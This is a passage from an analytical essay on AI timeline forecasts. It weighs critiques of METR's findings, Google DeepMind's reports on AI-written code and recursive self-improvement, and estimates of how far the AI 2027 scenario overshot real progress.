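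In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he largely endorsed METR's findings at first but came to think people were reading too much into them. He argues that the findings concern the automation of AI research and don't show how quickly an automated AI researcher would lead to AI that beats experts at everything. He finds it plausible that "fuzzy" tasks would delay that step. This objection applies less to the vague-request milestone, which concerns software for AI research. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments drove part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is separate from training compute.

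Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were catching up with evidence they should have accounted for months earlier. If so, part of the change in November corrected old forecasts rather than reflecting a sudden change in the models.

### No clear speed-up at Google DeepMind

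Google DeepMind gave a different account in October 2026. It found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

The 88% figure covers ordinary work, so it is closer to the vague-request milestone than a benchmark index is. But steering can include explaining at the start what a change should do, which isn't external feedback. Company rules may also require a person to take part even when the agent could have managed alone. The figure measures how often people were involved, so the share of changes that would have failed without their feedback could be much smaller.

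The remaining 12% isn't a success rate for vague projects either. Those changes may be small, precisely described or covered by good tests.

In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, but he may have had later models in mind, or meant that AI helped keep progress from slowing. He gave no figure that could replace the report's. His remark also isn't evidence that AI can work without external feedback, because AI can contribute a great deal to research while people review every result.

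### Which errors came from the gap

Naam comes closest to measuring the gap between forecast and outcome, comparing the AI 2027 scenario with work inside the companies as well as with METR's scale. The scenario's time horizon at 80% reliability was 111 times OpenAI's internal one and 114 times Google's.

For OpenAI, the excess is the product of two factors. The scenario was 3.4 times ahead of METR's scale, and METR's scale was 33 times ahead of the company's own work. Only the second factor could include the effect of missing feedback. Lifland's simpler method already allowed for a factor of 20 between METR's tasks and real work, which leaves an unexpected factor of about 1.7.

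At Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months, being 3.4 times ahead of the trend equals about 8 months of progress, and the unexpected factor equals a little over 3 months. By this rough estimate, most of the scenario's error came from overestimating progress on tidy tasks. If Naam used the curve that was later corrected, some of those 8 months came from a plotting mistake. The other 3 months can't all be attributed to feedback, because OpenAI's staff know their own systems and METR's human testers were newcomers.

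The errors found so far also go in both directions. The coding mistake and the published curve made AI 2027's forecast too early, while the authors' later model underestimated how much AI would be speeding up research by November 2026. These errors were easier to find than a wrong estimate of the feedback gap would be, because someone could inspect the code or compare a prediction with a new measurement. A forecast could get the date right with a gap estimate that was far too small, if research went faster than predicted and made up for it.

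Scoring the gap requires two dates: when agents first complete 80% of month-long projects with tests, and when they first do so from a vague description. The months between them are then multiplied by the pace of progress relative to 2024. At twice the 2024 pace, a three-month gap would count as six months, matching Lifland's estimate, and a nine-month gap would count as 18, matching FutureSearch's. No one has yet established the first date.
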